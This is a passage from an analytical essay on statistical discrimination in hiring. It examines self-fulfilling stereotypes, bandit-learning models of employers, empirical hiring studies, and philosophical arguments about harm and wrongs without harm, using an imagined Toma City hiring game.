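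Government action can also make things worse. Suppose the law requires employers to put equal shares of both groups in the demanding job, and Bs make up less than about a twelfth of the workforce. In this example, employers do best by keeping their standard for Ws and promoting some Bs who failed the test. Training now makes less difference to a B's prospects, and the share of Bs who train falls to 44%. (Coate and Loury also show that under other conditions the same law removes the difference for good.) The qualified share of a group with the same training costs can therefore be 56%, 49% or 44%, depending on how employers treat its members, and employers who believe the matching figure are right in each case.

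A belief can also become true without anyone's abilities or intentions changing. In *The Anatomy of Racial Inequality*, Loury imagines taxi drivers who avoid young black men because they fear robbery, although every racial group contains the same proportion of robbers. A young man who just wants to get home learns to expect a long wait and finds another way to travel. Someone who plans to rob a driver has more reason to wait. Suppose a thousand young black men want a taxi and ten of them are robbers. If the long waits put off 800 of the 990 honest passengers but only two of the robbers, then eight of the 198 men still hailing taxis are robbers, which raises the rate from 1% to about 4%.

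The drivers are now right about the young black men who hail taxis, but wrong if they think that young black men in general are more inclined to rob. They could check their belief against their own passengers for years without finding the mistake, because the honest people they deter never become passengers. Similarly, the adviser in Toma City mostly hires Tufas as doctors, so the belief that most of the city's good doctors are Tufas becomes true, but the belief that Wekis make poor doctors remains false.

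These are models and thought experiments, so they show what can happen, not how often it does. There is some experimental evidence that people adapt to expectations. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older study by Skrypnek and Snyder, in which male students divided stereotypically masculine and feminine tasks with a partner they couldn't see. The students gave more of the masculine tasks to partners they believed were men. In the next round, women who had been mistaken for men chose more masculine tasks for themselves.

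Gelpí and colleagues also ran a simulation in which agents gathered wood or stone, and could sell it only if a buyer correctly guessed which they were offering. The buyer learned to guess from the agents' group. Agents whose skills were unusual for their group then increasingly switched to the work the buyer expected of them, though they were worse at it. People playing a comparable game produced a similar feedback loop, and their choices were unrelated to how much they favoured social hierarchy. But most members of each simulated group shared a skill from the start, so the simulation shows expectations exaggerating a real difference, not creating one between identical groups.

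### Whether this kind of accuracy is an excuse

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that we shouldn't be too impressed by true predictions. They imagine two police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, which a software bug has made essentially random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the predictions seem to come true. Captain Rotation uses the predictions only to share out the difficult shifts and keeps the number of officers in each place the same. After a month, Captain Rotation has noticed that the predictions are no good, while Captain Deployment trusts them more than ever.

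King and Mertens call Captain Deployment's mistakes "errors without error signals". Her basic mistake is to treat the crime rate as separate from her own work, when her officers' presence affects how much crime they record. The employers in Coate and Loury's example could make the same mistake if they thought Bs' training rates had nothing to do with hiring.

Another of their examples is closer to Toma City. Doctors decide from a test that a patient in a coma has a poor outlook, so they withdraw life support and the patient dies. If they do this every time, they never find out whether the test is any good, and King and Mertens warn them not to become more confident in it just because nothing has contradicted it. An adviser who never hires a Weki has the same problem, because years without being proved wrong are no evidence that Wekis would have done badly.

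It is harder to decide whether anyone is to blame. According to King and Mertens, the person who made a prediction can say they were only trying to describe the world, and the person who used it can say they were only relying on that description. They see some merit in these replies and recommend making people more aware of such loops. That seems fair to people who couldn't have known about the loop, but someone who knows about it can't claim to have just responded to the facts. They may still have the excuse that they lacked influence, like the lone employer who couldn't change Bs' training decisions, but that excuse would work just as well if the belief were false.

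A version of this problem arises in philosophical debates about testimonial injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker too little credit because of prejudice about the speaker's group. In *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice*, de Bruin (2025) asks what happens if the low opinion becomes correct. He draws on a study by Glover and colleagues of a French supermarket chain, where cashiers of North African or Sub-Saharan origin scanned products more slowly under prejudiced managers. This was most likely because these managers interacted with them less and supervised them less. Under other managers, the same cashiers did better than their colleagues. A prejudiced manager who measured their speed would therefore have found evidence for his low opinion of them, even though the slower work depended on who managed them.

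De Bruin accepts that the managers' low opinion was accurate, so he denies that it wronged the cashiers in the way that disbelieving a reliable witness would. He still calls the situation unjust, because the managers' behaviour caused the poor performance and the cashiers couldn't reasonably have prevented it. This is a good reason to think that accuracy alone doesn't make a judgement innocent. But it doesn't refute the harmlessness argument, because that argument is about choosers without ill will and these managers were prejudiced.

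It also matters when the evidence became available. De Bruin quotes Fricker on Marge Sherwood in *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Her fiancé's father dismisses her suspicions as female hysteria, and she becomes so frustrated that she begins to seem hysterical. Fricker says that this can't justify his original judgement, since he had no evidence for it when he made it. The same goes for the first employers who treated Bs as less likely to train. An employer who looks at the training figures twenty years later has much better evidence. But those figures show only how many Bs train, and it would be a mistake to infer that Bs are less capable or less willing to work. Loury thinks people are especially likely to make this mistake about black Americans, and that it makes them less inclined to look for causes in the way society treats that group.

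### Beliefs that fit the evidence and may still be faulty

The later employer's mistake is a case of a more general one. *Beyond accuracy* (Munton 2019) distinguishes the accuracy of a statistical belief from its projectability, which is whether we can legitimately extend it to cases we haven't observed. We usually have some idea, often unspoken, of when a statistic would still hold, and that idea can be wrong even if the statistic is right. The 49% figure for Bs is right as long as employers reject Bs with unclear results, but it is a poor guide to what Bs would do if employers stopped rejecting them. Taxi drivers who started picking up everyone would eventually find that 1% of their young black passengers were robbers, not 4%.

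Munton's point applies to any statistic, not just to ones about race or sex. A restaurant that closes on Mondays has no Monday customers, but the owner would be wrong to conclude that nobody wants to eat out on a Monday. The adviser who has hired only Tufa doctors can make the same kind of mistake, because "All our good doctors are Tufas" is true but doesn't show how a Weki would do.

Munton later argues, in *Lost in (Modal) Space* (2023), that proportioning our beliefs to the evidence can help us learn how the world is while making it harder to learn how it could be. In a sorted Toma City, for instance, someone who expects every Weki they meet to be a cleaner will usually be right, but may find it harder to see that Wekis could just as well be doctors. Munton thinks it can sometimes be reasonable to neglect statistics about groups for reasons like this.

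Other philosophers, including Rima Basu and Renée Bolinger, defend versions of moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. In a common example, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995 when a woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was black, as were most of the staff but few of the members, so her guess had some statistical support. Basu argues that a belief like this can itself wrong the person it is about. (Beeghly similarly argues that we can discriminate wrongfully in thought, even if we keep the thought to ourselves.) Bolinger emphasises that the same people suffer such errors repeatedly, so mistakes that look small individually add up to a serious wrong. On either view, the woman needed better evidence than she had.

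Evidentialists, who hold that evidence alone settles what we should believe, can agree that she behaved badly. They would say she could believe that Franklin was probably on the staff and still have a duty to ask before giving him orders. Evidentialists can also point out that we need accurate beliefs about unequal groups in order to help them. A minister who refused to believe that fewer Bs than Ws had trained wouldn't know there was a problem to fix. De Bruin, who isn't arguing for evidentialism as such, uses an everyday case to defend applying group statistics to individuals: we give only moderate weight to medical advice from a stranger, because most strangers aren't doctors, and we do no injustice to the occasional stranger who is one.

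Defenders of moral encroachment can reply that they object only to settling on a conclusion about a particular person, not to using statistics or estimating probabilities. This is reasonable, but it makes their view less useful against the Toma City adviser, who never has to reach a conclusion about the Weki applicant. Estimates of 0.91 for the Tufa and 0.5 for the Weki are enough to decide who gets the job. A stricter standard for belief would stop the adviser from telling the mayor that Wekis make poor doctors, which the evidence doesn't support anyway, but it wouldn't change any of the hires.

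### How often stereotypes are accurate

The examples so far involve beliefs about groups that are false, or true for a troubling reason. The psychologist Lee Jussim thinks his field has paid far too much attention to such cases. His *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015) reviews decades of research and concludes that people's beliefs about groups are usually at least moderately accurate, and often highly accurate. He considers self-fulfilling effects real and occasionally powerful, but on average "weak, fragile, and fleeting". His *Unasked Questions* (2018) calls stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology, but acknowledges that some stereotypes are inaccurate.

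Much of the dispute is about research on teachers. King and Mertens give the example of the best-known experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968. The researchers told teachers that a test had identified children who were about to make great progress, but they had picked these children, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the other children's. Jussim points to several failed replications of classic studies of this kind and to meta-analyses that found small or at best moderate effects. He concludes that teachers' expectations match pupils' results mainly because teachers can tell which pupils are doing well.

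Jussim's critics question what it means for a stereotype to be accurate. Bian and Cimpian distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "nine in ten Tufa doctors succeed", from generic ones, such as "Tufas are good doctors", which don't specify a number. They doubt that social judgements are rational, whether stereotypes are statistical or generic. In a reply published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology as *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim accuses critics of a "processistic fallacy". He says they identify a mental process that could distort people's beliefs and assume the beliefs are therefore inaccurate, without comparing them with the facts.

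Jussim is right that how someone arrived at a belief doesn't tell us whether it is true. His evidence is also a good reason not to assume that real stereotypes arise as they do in Toma City. People learn about groups from neighbours, colleagues and official statistics as well as from those they have hired, and anyone who thinks that two real groups are identical in some respect has to show it. But in Toma City the researchers set the success rates, so we can compare beliefs with facts, as Jussim asks. An estimate of 0.5 for Wekis is wrong by 40 percentage points, whatever he found about stereotypes in general.

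Evidence that beliefs are accurate doesn't explain why groups differ, either. The employers in Coate and Loury's example would score perfectly on a test of stereotype accuracy, since exactly 49% of Bs have trained. Jussim's evidence that self-fulfilling effects are small is more relevant, but a teacher's effect on a pupil differs from the effect of a whole labour market on people deciding whether to train. If researchers changed one employer's beliefs in the model, they would find almost no effect on how many Bs trained, even though the beliefs that employers share account for the whole difference between the groups.

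## Whether the choices are optimal, and for whom

An employer may lose nothing by acting on a faulty belief about a group. The second premise of the harmlessness argument is that the chooser, here the employer, follows the policy that best serves their own goal, given what they now believe. That can be true even if another policy would have served the chooser just as well, or served other people better.

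### Regret in the hiring game

Researchers who study bandits judge a policy by its regret, which is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. If p* is the best option's chance of success and pₜ is the chance of the option chosen in round t, then over N rounds

Regret(N) = (p* − p₁) + (p* − p₂) + … + (p* − p_N)

If three villages succeeded 90% of the time and the fourth only 60%, each hire from the fourth would add 0.3 to the regret, and ten such hires would lower the expected score by three points. In the actual game every village succeeds 90% of the time, so each hire adds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 to the regret, and every policy has the same expected score of 36. Every policy also carries the same risk, with an 82% chance of a score between 34 and 38.

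The adviser doesn't know that the two groups are identical. Suppose the adviser starts out treating every success rate as equally likely. After ten Tufa successes and no other hires, the adviser puts a Tufa's chance of success at 0.92 and a Weki's at 0.5, and so expects to lose 0.42 of a point by hiring a Weki. The true expected loss is zero, but the premise still holds because it concerns what the chooser believes.

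So in the pure case, the sorting doesn't leave the mayor worse off, but the adviser can't defend it as necessary for good hiring either. Anyone who objects to it needs a reason other than efficiency.

### When some applicants are better than others

Efficiency matters once individuals differ, even if each group contains the same mix of people. Suppose one candidate from each of two groups applies for a job, and each candidate's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An employer who always hires from the same group gets an average ability of 1/2. An employer who can tell which candidate is better does better than that. The better candidate's ability is below x only if both candidates' abilities are, which has probability x², so the average is

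E[better of two] = ∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3

Always hiring from one group therefore lowers the average ability of hires by 1/6. Over forty jobs, the employer gets a total ability of 20 instead of about 26.7, and about half the jobs go to the weaker candidate.

The loss depends on what the employer can find out. If they see only each candidate's group, every policy yields 1/2 on average, so again none performs better than the others. We can object on grounds of efficiency only if we can point to an exam, a reference or an interview that the employer could use, or learn to use, to tell candidates apart.

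The employer's loss is also small when few candidates are excluded. The best of n candidates has an average ability of n/(n + 1). If ten candidates come from the majority and one from the minority, an employer who ignores the minority candidate gets an average of 10/11 instead of 11/12. The difference is 1/132, or less than 1%, which the employer might never notice. The minority candidate would have been the best of the eleven one time in eleven, and now has no chance of being hired. So the employer's loss is a poor guide to the candidate's, and an objection based only on efficiency weakens as the excluded group gets smaller.

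### Firms that learn from one another's hires

Small groups are also the ones that employers are most likely to go on misjudging. Komiyama and Noda show why with a model in which many firms hire in turn. Each firm fills one job, finds out how good its worker is and leaves the market, and every later firm can see the record. Firms can also see something about each candidate before hiring. In the simplest version this is a single score, x, and

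skill = θ · x + luck

where θ is the amount of skill that each point of the score indicates. It is the same for both groups, but the firms don't know that, so they estimate it separately for each. This is not a foolish thing to do. Referees may write differently about men and women, for example, and a firm that read all letters in the same way could be unfair to one of them. Each firm then hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill.

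Suppose that θ is really 1 for everyone. The firms have estimated it correctly for the majority, but their estimate for the minority is 0.3 because the first few minority hires were unlucky. Scores average 3, with a standard deviation of 2, as in Komiyama and Noda's simulations. A minority candidate with an excellent score of 6 then has a predicted skill of 1.8 (0.3 × 6) and loses the job to a majority candidate with a below-average score of 2, whose predicted skill is 2. The firm thinks it has gained 0.2 in skill, but on average it has lost 4, because the minority candidate's expected skill is really 6.

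Firms are less likely to discover the mistake when they have more majority candidates to choose from. An average minority candidate has a predicted skill of 0.9 and gets the job if every majority candidate scores below that. With one candidate from each group, this happens about one time in seven. Each of these hires gives later firms more evidence about the minority, and the estimate moves towards the truth. With ten majority candidates, the chance is about one in 200 million, so firms go on hiring from the majority and learn nothing more about the minority. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation.

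They measure regret against firms that know θ from the start. When one candidate from each group applies for every job, expected regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, N, or more slowly. The error in an estimate from n results shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the loss per hire shrinks with it. Total regret therefore grows roughly in line with 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is about 2√N. A hundred times as many hires bring at most about ten times as much regret, so the average loss per hire approaches zero.

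When the groups are unequal in size, expected regret can grow in proportion to the number of hires, N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per hire barely falls. Komiyama and Noda prove this for jobs with one minority candidate and more than log₂ N majority candidates. The threshold roughly reflects the chance that all K majority candidates for a job are below average, which is 1/2ᴷ. If K is more than log₂ N, that chance is less than 1/N, so we should expect it to happen less than once in N hires. Ten majority candidates per job are enough for a thousand hires, and twenty for a million. The firms won't always underestimate the minority, but the chance that they do so permanently falls very slowly, if at all, as N grows. In simulations with a thousand hires and two minority candidates per job, permanent underestimation was rare with two majority candidates and became more common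 with 10, 30 and 100.

Equal numbers don't guarantee a quick recovery either. Firms return to a neglected group when they meet a weak candidate from the favoured group, which happens less often if candidates are much alike. In Toma City, all the applicants from a village look the same to the adviser, so a neglected village isn't chosen until the favourite fails or the adviser decides to explore.

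The result also depends on the firms treating the two groups as unrelated, as the simulated adviser in Toma City treats the villages. The model is most convincing where employers have good reason to interpret the two groups' credentials differently but little data with which to do so.

### Who pays for the missing evidence

None of these firms could profit by changing its choice alone. In a simpler, hypothetical market, everyone knows that majority workers succeed 60% of the time, and nobody has hired a minority worker. With flat beliefs, firms put a minority worker's chance of success at 50%. A firm with one job to fill therefore expects to lose 0.1 by hiring a minority worker. If the worker fails, later firms go back to hiring majority workers and lose nothing. If the worker succeeds, the estimate for minority workers rises to 67%, and each later firm expects to gain 0.067 by hiring a minority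 worker instead of a majority worker.

Since the firms think success and failure equally likely, the trial is worth at least 0.033 to each later firm. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost once more than three firms follow. If a hundred follow, the trial costs 0.1 and brings an expected benefit of at least 3.3, none of which goes to the firm that pays. This benefit is what economists call an externality, an effect on others that the person causing it has no reason to consider.

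The premise about optimal choice therefore holds for each firm but not for the firms as a whole, because a single employer filling all those jobs would run the trial. An employer with many vacancies also can't defend itself in the same way as a shop that hires one assistant every few years. If it never tries anyone from an unfamiliar group, it may be failing by its own standards.

But even an employer who looked far ahead would count only its own gains and losses. In Komiyama and Noda's model, early firms save the cost of learning about the minority, and later firms then hire worse workers than they could have. Those later firms do at least save the cost of a trial themselves. The minority candidates who apply to them save nothing, and lose jobs that they would have won if earlier firms had learned more. Regret doesn't measure that loss directly, since it counts only the skill of whoever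 gets the job. (Komiyama and Noda study subsidies and interview quotas as ways to make firms learn more.)

### Whether a small early lead grows

Whether evidence runs out in this way depends partly on what kind of news a job produces, according to a model by Arjada Bardhi, Yingni Guo and Bruno Strulovici that Onuchic (2023) describes in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*. If employers learn from good news, early discrimination corrects itself, and similar workers end up with similar treatment on average. If employers learn from bad news, early discrimination spirals, and workers who were almost equal at the start can have very different careers.

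Suppose a laboratory has one research post and two candidates. It thinks Ann is 52% likely to be capable and Bea 50%. A capable researcher makes a discovery in half of all years, and an incapable one never does. The laboratory hires Ann. If she discovers nothing in her first year, the chance that she is capable falls to 35%, and the laboratory has reason to give the post to Bea.

Now suppose the job is guarding a warehouse. A capable guard never lets a burglar in, and an incapable one does so in half of all years. After one year without a burglary, the chance that Ann is capable rises from 52% to 68%, and after two it is 81%. If she is capable, the owner will never have a reason to replace her. So Bea has at least a 52% chance of never getting the job, because of an initial difference of two percentage points.

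Toma City is more like the warehouse than the laboratory. Nine in ten hires do well, so choosing a Tufa doctor usually gives people another reason to choose one. The same may be true of many ordinary jobs in which most people are competent and only failures attract attention. According to Onuchic, an employer in the model who could choose how to learn would choose to learn from good news, so the employer would not want the spiral either.

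### Sorting that is stable or even efficient

In other models, identical groups stay sorted even though nobody lacks information about them. Onuchic describes a 2013 model by Marcin Pęski and Balázs Szentes in which people who differ only in their group meet at random in pairs and can form profitable partnerships. If people expect their own group to refuse to work with anyone who has had an outside partner, they may turn down outsiders for that reason alone. For example, someone who could earn 10 today with an outsider, but would then lose 15 in later business with their own group, does best to refuse.

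These people needn't dislike outsiders or think them less able, and they are right about what would happen if they broke the rule. Each person's choice is therefore optimal, yet people in both groups miss partnerships that would have benefited them. More evidence about the other group wouldn't help, because people already know that its members are good partners.

Sorting is harder to criticise when it increases total output. Norman (2003), in *Statistical Discrimination and Efficiency*, finds that a planner who cared about total welfare would sometimes treat two groups differently, because specialisation can reduce how many people end up in the wrong job. If most Ws train for skilled work and most Bs don't, employers can use a worker's group to help guess whether that worker has trained. But the planner then has to train some Ws who find training hard and leave out some Bs who would find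 it easy.

Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, give a worked example, presented here with two groups of equal size. A complex task requires training and a simple one doesn't. Output per head is √(C × S), where C is the share of the population doing the complex task with training and S is the share doing the simple task, so the economy needs both. Training is free for half of each group and costs 0.1 for the other half. The planner can't see who has trained, and a test for it is right only two times in three.

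| Who trains | Output per head | Training cost per head | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Only people who can train for free | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| All Ws and no Bs | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.475 |

When everyone trains, half do the simple task and waste their training. When only the people with free training train, the planner has to rely on the test and puts many of them in the wrong job. Training all the Ws and none of the Bs avoids both problems. The planner could pay the Ws as before and give every B the average wage of 0.5. Nobody would be worse off than when everyone trained, and half the Bs would save the cost of training.

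So sorting identical groups need not be wasteful. But the gain comes from having half the population specialise and letting employers see which half. Dividing people by whether they were born on an odd or an even date would work equally well if employers could see the date. Swapping the groups would also leave the total unchanged, so efficiency is no reason for the Bs in particular to do the simple work. And the Bs do well here only because a planner compensates them. Fang and Moro note that when output just adds up across tasks and doesn't need a balance of both, the planner can support the specialisation only by taking resources from the disadvantaged group.

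A market has no planner to arrange compensation. Moro and Norman (2003) study a competitive market in which two groups with the same distribution of abilities may specialise and so differ in training, average wages and jobs. Making the groups equal may require making the favoured one worse off. In Coate and Loury's model, the Bs could reach the Ws' position without making the Ws worse off. Where the favoured group gains from the arrangement, its members have a reason to keep it, even if employers' beliefs change.

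Employers may have their own reason to keep discriminating. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, examining workers takes effort, and an employer can choose whom to examine closely. Workers whom the employer examines in a favourable way have more reason to become productive, which gives the employer more reason to concentrate on them. Under some conditions, the employer prefers this discriminatory outcome to any other, so it is optimal, but only for the employer. This happens although the groups start out identical, and their relative size makes no difference.

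### Evidence from two large employers

These models show possibilities, but two studies of real hiring give some idea of what happens in practice. *Learning to Discriminate on the Job* (Benson and Lepage, 2025) followed 7,615 new department managers at a large American retailer between 2009 and 2016. The managers chose workers from shortlists that human resources staff drew up from a common pool of applicants. Turnover was high and costly, so Benson and Lepage counted a hire as a bad experience if the worker quit or the manager fired them within three months.

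Managers whose first black hires left early hired about 14% fewer black workers over the next three rounds of hiring and 5% fewer over the three after that. Bad first experiences with white workers had no comparable lasting effect. Benson and Lepage estimate that first experiences reduced later black hiring by 7.3% overall, or about a thousand hires a year across the firm. This total is uncertain, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, but the decline after a bad first experience is clearer.

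Two findings are evidence against the alternative explanation that managers who disliked black workers both drove them away and avoided hiring more of them. Managers who took unusually long to hire their first black worker were no more likely to have a bad experience with that person. And after a bad experience, a manager's next black hires were less likely to leave early, which suggests that the manager had begun to demand more of black applicants. If so, these managers were probably turning down some applicants who would have done as well as the people they hired.

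Other results fit the learning models only in part. Over the next three rounds, black hiring fell by 46% in areas with relatively few black residents and by 13% elsewhere, as we would expect if small groups are the easiest to avoid, though the statistical evidence for a difference is weak. But managers didn't respond to the experiences of other managers in the same store, whereas the firms in Komiyama and Noda's model learn from every hire in the market. Managers who ignore one another's results have even less evidence to correct an unlucky start. This pattern is closer to the results of *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage 2024), which used a model and a laboratory experiment. Employers there learned from their own hires, and bad impressions lasted longer than good ones.

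The study can't establish that black and white applicants were identical. Among the people managers hired, 21% of black workers and 19% of white workers quit or lost their jobs within three months, and average tenure was 5.6 and 6.1 months respectively. These figures are close, but they don't cover the applicants managers turned down, and how long someone stays depends partly on how the manager treats them. Benson and Lepage's argument doesn't require identical groups, though. They compare managers who had good luck with their first hires to managers who had bad luck, and one worker who leaves early is weak evidence about the next applicant even if the groups differ slightly.

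*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) examines a different stage of hiring, the choice of whom to interview, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Li and colleagues asked what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen whom to interview. One algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so it favoured applicants unlike those the company had already interviewed. Both learned from applications made before 2018, and the researchers compared their choices with the recruiters' choices on later applications.

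| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Share of interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| The algorithm that only exploited | 4.2% | 32% |
| The algorithm that also explored | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring figures for the algorithms are estimates, because most of the people they picked were never interviewed. Li and colleagues used the results of similar applicants who were interviewed to estimate how the others would have done. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed faults that the data didn't record. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. The few applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better at interview than those whom lenient recruiters let through, so the recruiters don't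 seem to have noticed much of use that the data missed.

This study can't show that the groups were identical either. An applicant counted as good if the company offered them a job and they accepted, so any bias among the interviewers would affect the measure. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 people in the earlier data. They do show that individual applicants differed a great deal and that the recruiters were bad at telling them apart. The company's situation is therefore very different from the pure version of Toma City, where no way of choosing is better than any other.

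If the estimates are right, the recruiters' choices were not optimal even for the company, which could have interviewed more Black and Hispanic applicants and hired a larger share of the people it interviewed. But the exploring algorithm did slightly worse over the study period than the one that only exploited. The difference seemed to disappear by the end, although the figures are too noisy to be sure. For most of that period, someone who objected to the recruiters' choices only because they were inefficient would have had to prefer the exploiting algorithm, which interviewed the fewest Black and Hispanic applicants.

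## Whether anyone is harmed or disrespected

In the pure version of Toma City, the mayor loses nothing by sorting, so any objection must concern the applicants. The third premise of the harmlessness argument is that a locally optimal policy under accurate beliefs harms no one, and the fourth is that what harms no one is not unjust. An applicant could dispute the third premise by pointing to a loss, or the fourth by pointing to a wrong other than harm, such as disrespect.

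### Jobs that somebody has to lose

The adviser can make a good case that the sorting harms nobody. The number of jobs is fixed, and a Weki who doesn't get a medical post has no better claim to it than the Tufa who does. If the adviser had picked the Weki instead, the Tufa could have made the same complaint.

The fixed number of jobs doesn't by itself show that no one is harmed. A thief who takes $100 from one person and gives it to another leaves the total unchanged but still harms the first. The adviser differs from the thief because the Weki never owned the job. The defence therefore depends on the point about claims. Whether equal claims entitle people to equal chances is a separate question.

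Some Wekis lose jobs because of the sorting. Suppose that in each of a hundred cities, ten Tufas have succeeded and the adviser, a Thompson sampler with flat priors, has tried nobody else. The next job goes to a Weki in about 7 of these cities, whereas a lottery among the four applicants would give it to a Weki in 25. So about 18 fewer Wekis get a job. We can't tell which of the 93 rejected Wekis would have won the lottery, but the loss is still real, just as a factory's pollution is still harmful when nobody knows whose illness it caused.

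The adviser can answer that 54 Tufas would miss out on a job because of the lottery. Every way of filling a scarce post leaves someone worse off than they would have been under another. If being worse off in this sense counts as harm, an honest exam harms everyone who fails it, and the third premise is false of every employer. The premise is only interesting if harm is defined more narrowly.

### Worse off than what

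One way to narrow the idea is to consider people's lives as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes local from global disadvantage, and the same distinction applies to harm, since losing a job is different from having a worse life overall. Discrimination always involves a disadvantage, so if local harm were enough to make an act wrong, all discrimination would be wrong by definition. The philosopher Shu Ishida avoids this result by holding that only overall harm makes discrimination wrong.

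The difference matters in a fully sorted Toma City. Suppose every resident applies for four jobs in their lifetime, one in each class of work. A lottery would give each resident one job on average, but 32% would get none (0.75⁴). Sorting gives everyone exactly one. A Tufa doctor who wanted to practise law has lost something, but if the four classes are equally good, nobody's prospects are worse overall.

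Suppose that two of the classes pay $90,000 and the other two $30,000. A lottery gives everyone expected pay of $60,000, while sorting gives the people of two villages $90,000 and those of the other two $30,000. If overall harm is what counts, this sorting harms half the city, even though sorting people into equally good jobs may harm nobody.

We also have to decide whom to compare. A Weki who sees that all the doctors are Tufas is worse off than they are, but this doesn't show that anyone has made her worse off. If every Tufa inherited money from abroad, the Wekis would fall behind without losing anything. Berndt Rasmussen (2018), in *Harm and Discrimination*, therefore compares a person's actual position with the position they would otherwise have been in. Comparisons with other people are still useful as evidence, because the way the adviser treats Tufas suggests how the adviser would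 have treated this Weki if she had been a Tufa.

Even then, we need to say what would have happened otherwise. Slavny and Parr (2015), in *Harmless Discrimination*, set out several answers that Lippert-Rasmussen considers. The simplest is to imagine that the discriminatory act didn't happen and everything else stayed the same. Suppose a hospital turns an applicant down if either of two managers objects, and both have learned to avoid Wekis. By that comparison, the manager who objects first leaves a rejected Weki no worse off, because his colleague would have objected anyway. She does have a complaint if we compare her position with one in which nobody discriminates against her from then on. Lippert-Rasmussen also considers a comparison with a world in which everyone acts permissibly. That doesn't help here, because we would already have to know whether the adviser's choices are permissible.

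### Small harms that add up

Harm-based accounts can also look beyond the individual applicant. Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson attribute much of the harm of discrimination to patterns that many separate acts contribute to. They also give extra weight to harms to people who are already badly off. On this view, the adviser's early choices do little harm, because the villages start out equal. But once Rekus do most of the cleaning and earn the least, turning down a Reku doctor adds to an existing disadvantage.

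An employer may reply that a single choice makes no difference to such a large pattern. In *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, Mogensen answers with a version of an example from Derek Parfit. A machine gives a victim electric shocks, and each of many torturers turns the dial up by an amount too small for the victim to feel. Together they cause terrible pain, and it is hard to believe that none of them does anything wrong. Mogensen concludes that we have more reason to avoid an act if it belongs to a pattern of similar acts with a very bad result. He acknowledges that some philosophers doubt that steps which make no difference separately could ever make a difference together.

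Hiring is an easier case than the torture machine, because the person who misses out on a job certainly notices, and a village's share of the medical posts is the sum of individual hires. Other harms may depend on a threshold. Perhaps people start to think of cleaning as Reku work only when enough Rekus do it. Most hires then change nothing, but an employer can't know which one will. Suppose 1,000 employers each hire one cleaner, and the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. Choosing a Reku then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the threshold. Toma City has about 25,000 Rekus, so the expected harm is as great as harming 25 of them for certain.

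In the game, one adviser fills all forty jobs, so they can't say that the pattern would have arisen without them. The encyclopedia mentions another defence, that principles of justice may apply only to a society's main institutions. This might excuse a shopkeeper who hires one assistant, but the adviser can't easily use it, because they allocate a whole city's jobs on the mayor's behalf.

### What happens when others learn the stereotype

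When a Weki loses a medical post, a Tufa gains it. But when people come to believe that Wekis make poor doctors, the resulting losses may have no matching gain. Patients may avoid the city's only Weki surgeon, and a teacher may steer a Weki pupil away from chemistry. These losses fall on people who never applied to the adviser, so pointing out that the number of jobs is fixed does not address them.

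The adviser can spread this stereotype without believing it. Even if they know that their estimate of 0.5 for Wekis reflects ignorance, they still fill the hospital with Tufas, and other people see the result. In the psychologists' experiments, people who only watched someone else's choices rated the groups at least as unequally as those who made the choices. So an adviser whose own beliefs are well supported can predictably cause false and damaging beliefs in others, and this is the most convincing counterexample to the third premise. The adviser may say that other people are responsible for their own conclusions. That could reduce the adviser's share of the blame, but Wekis would still be harmed.

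This objection requires other people to notice the pattern. Mogensen discusses a similar limit to harm-based arguments against racial profiling, the police practice of giving some racial groups extra scrutiny because of crime statistics. Annabelle Lever objects that profiling publicly links black people with crime, and Randall Kennedy objects that it adds to resentment of the police. Both effects seem to depend on people knowing about the profiling. Benjamin Eidelson accepts that secret and entirely harmless profiling might in some imaginable circumstances face "no substantial moral objection". Mogensen finds this hard to accept, since most opponents of profiling would still object if the police kept it secret. An employer can also hide their reasons from the public, but would find it much harder to hide who works at the hospital.

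### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

The fourth premise is false if people can be wronged without being harmed. Slavny and Parr argue that they can. In their main example, Helen is an admissions officer at Cambridge who dislikes being around students with dark skin. She thinks it would be wrong to harm them, so whenever she rejects one for this reason, she uses her connections to get them an extra place at Oxford. The applicants like the two universities equally, and Helen hides her motives so well that people think she promotes racial equality.

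These applicants lose a place at Cambridge, which might count as a local harm. Slavny and Parr therefore change the example so that Helen rejects nobody and gives dark-skinned applicants the additional option of Oxford. In a further version, the applicants prefer Oxford, so she does them a favour. Slavny and Parr think she still acts wrongly, because she does it to avoid the applicants' company. They make the same point about a man who votes against hiring someone because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her.

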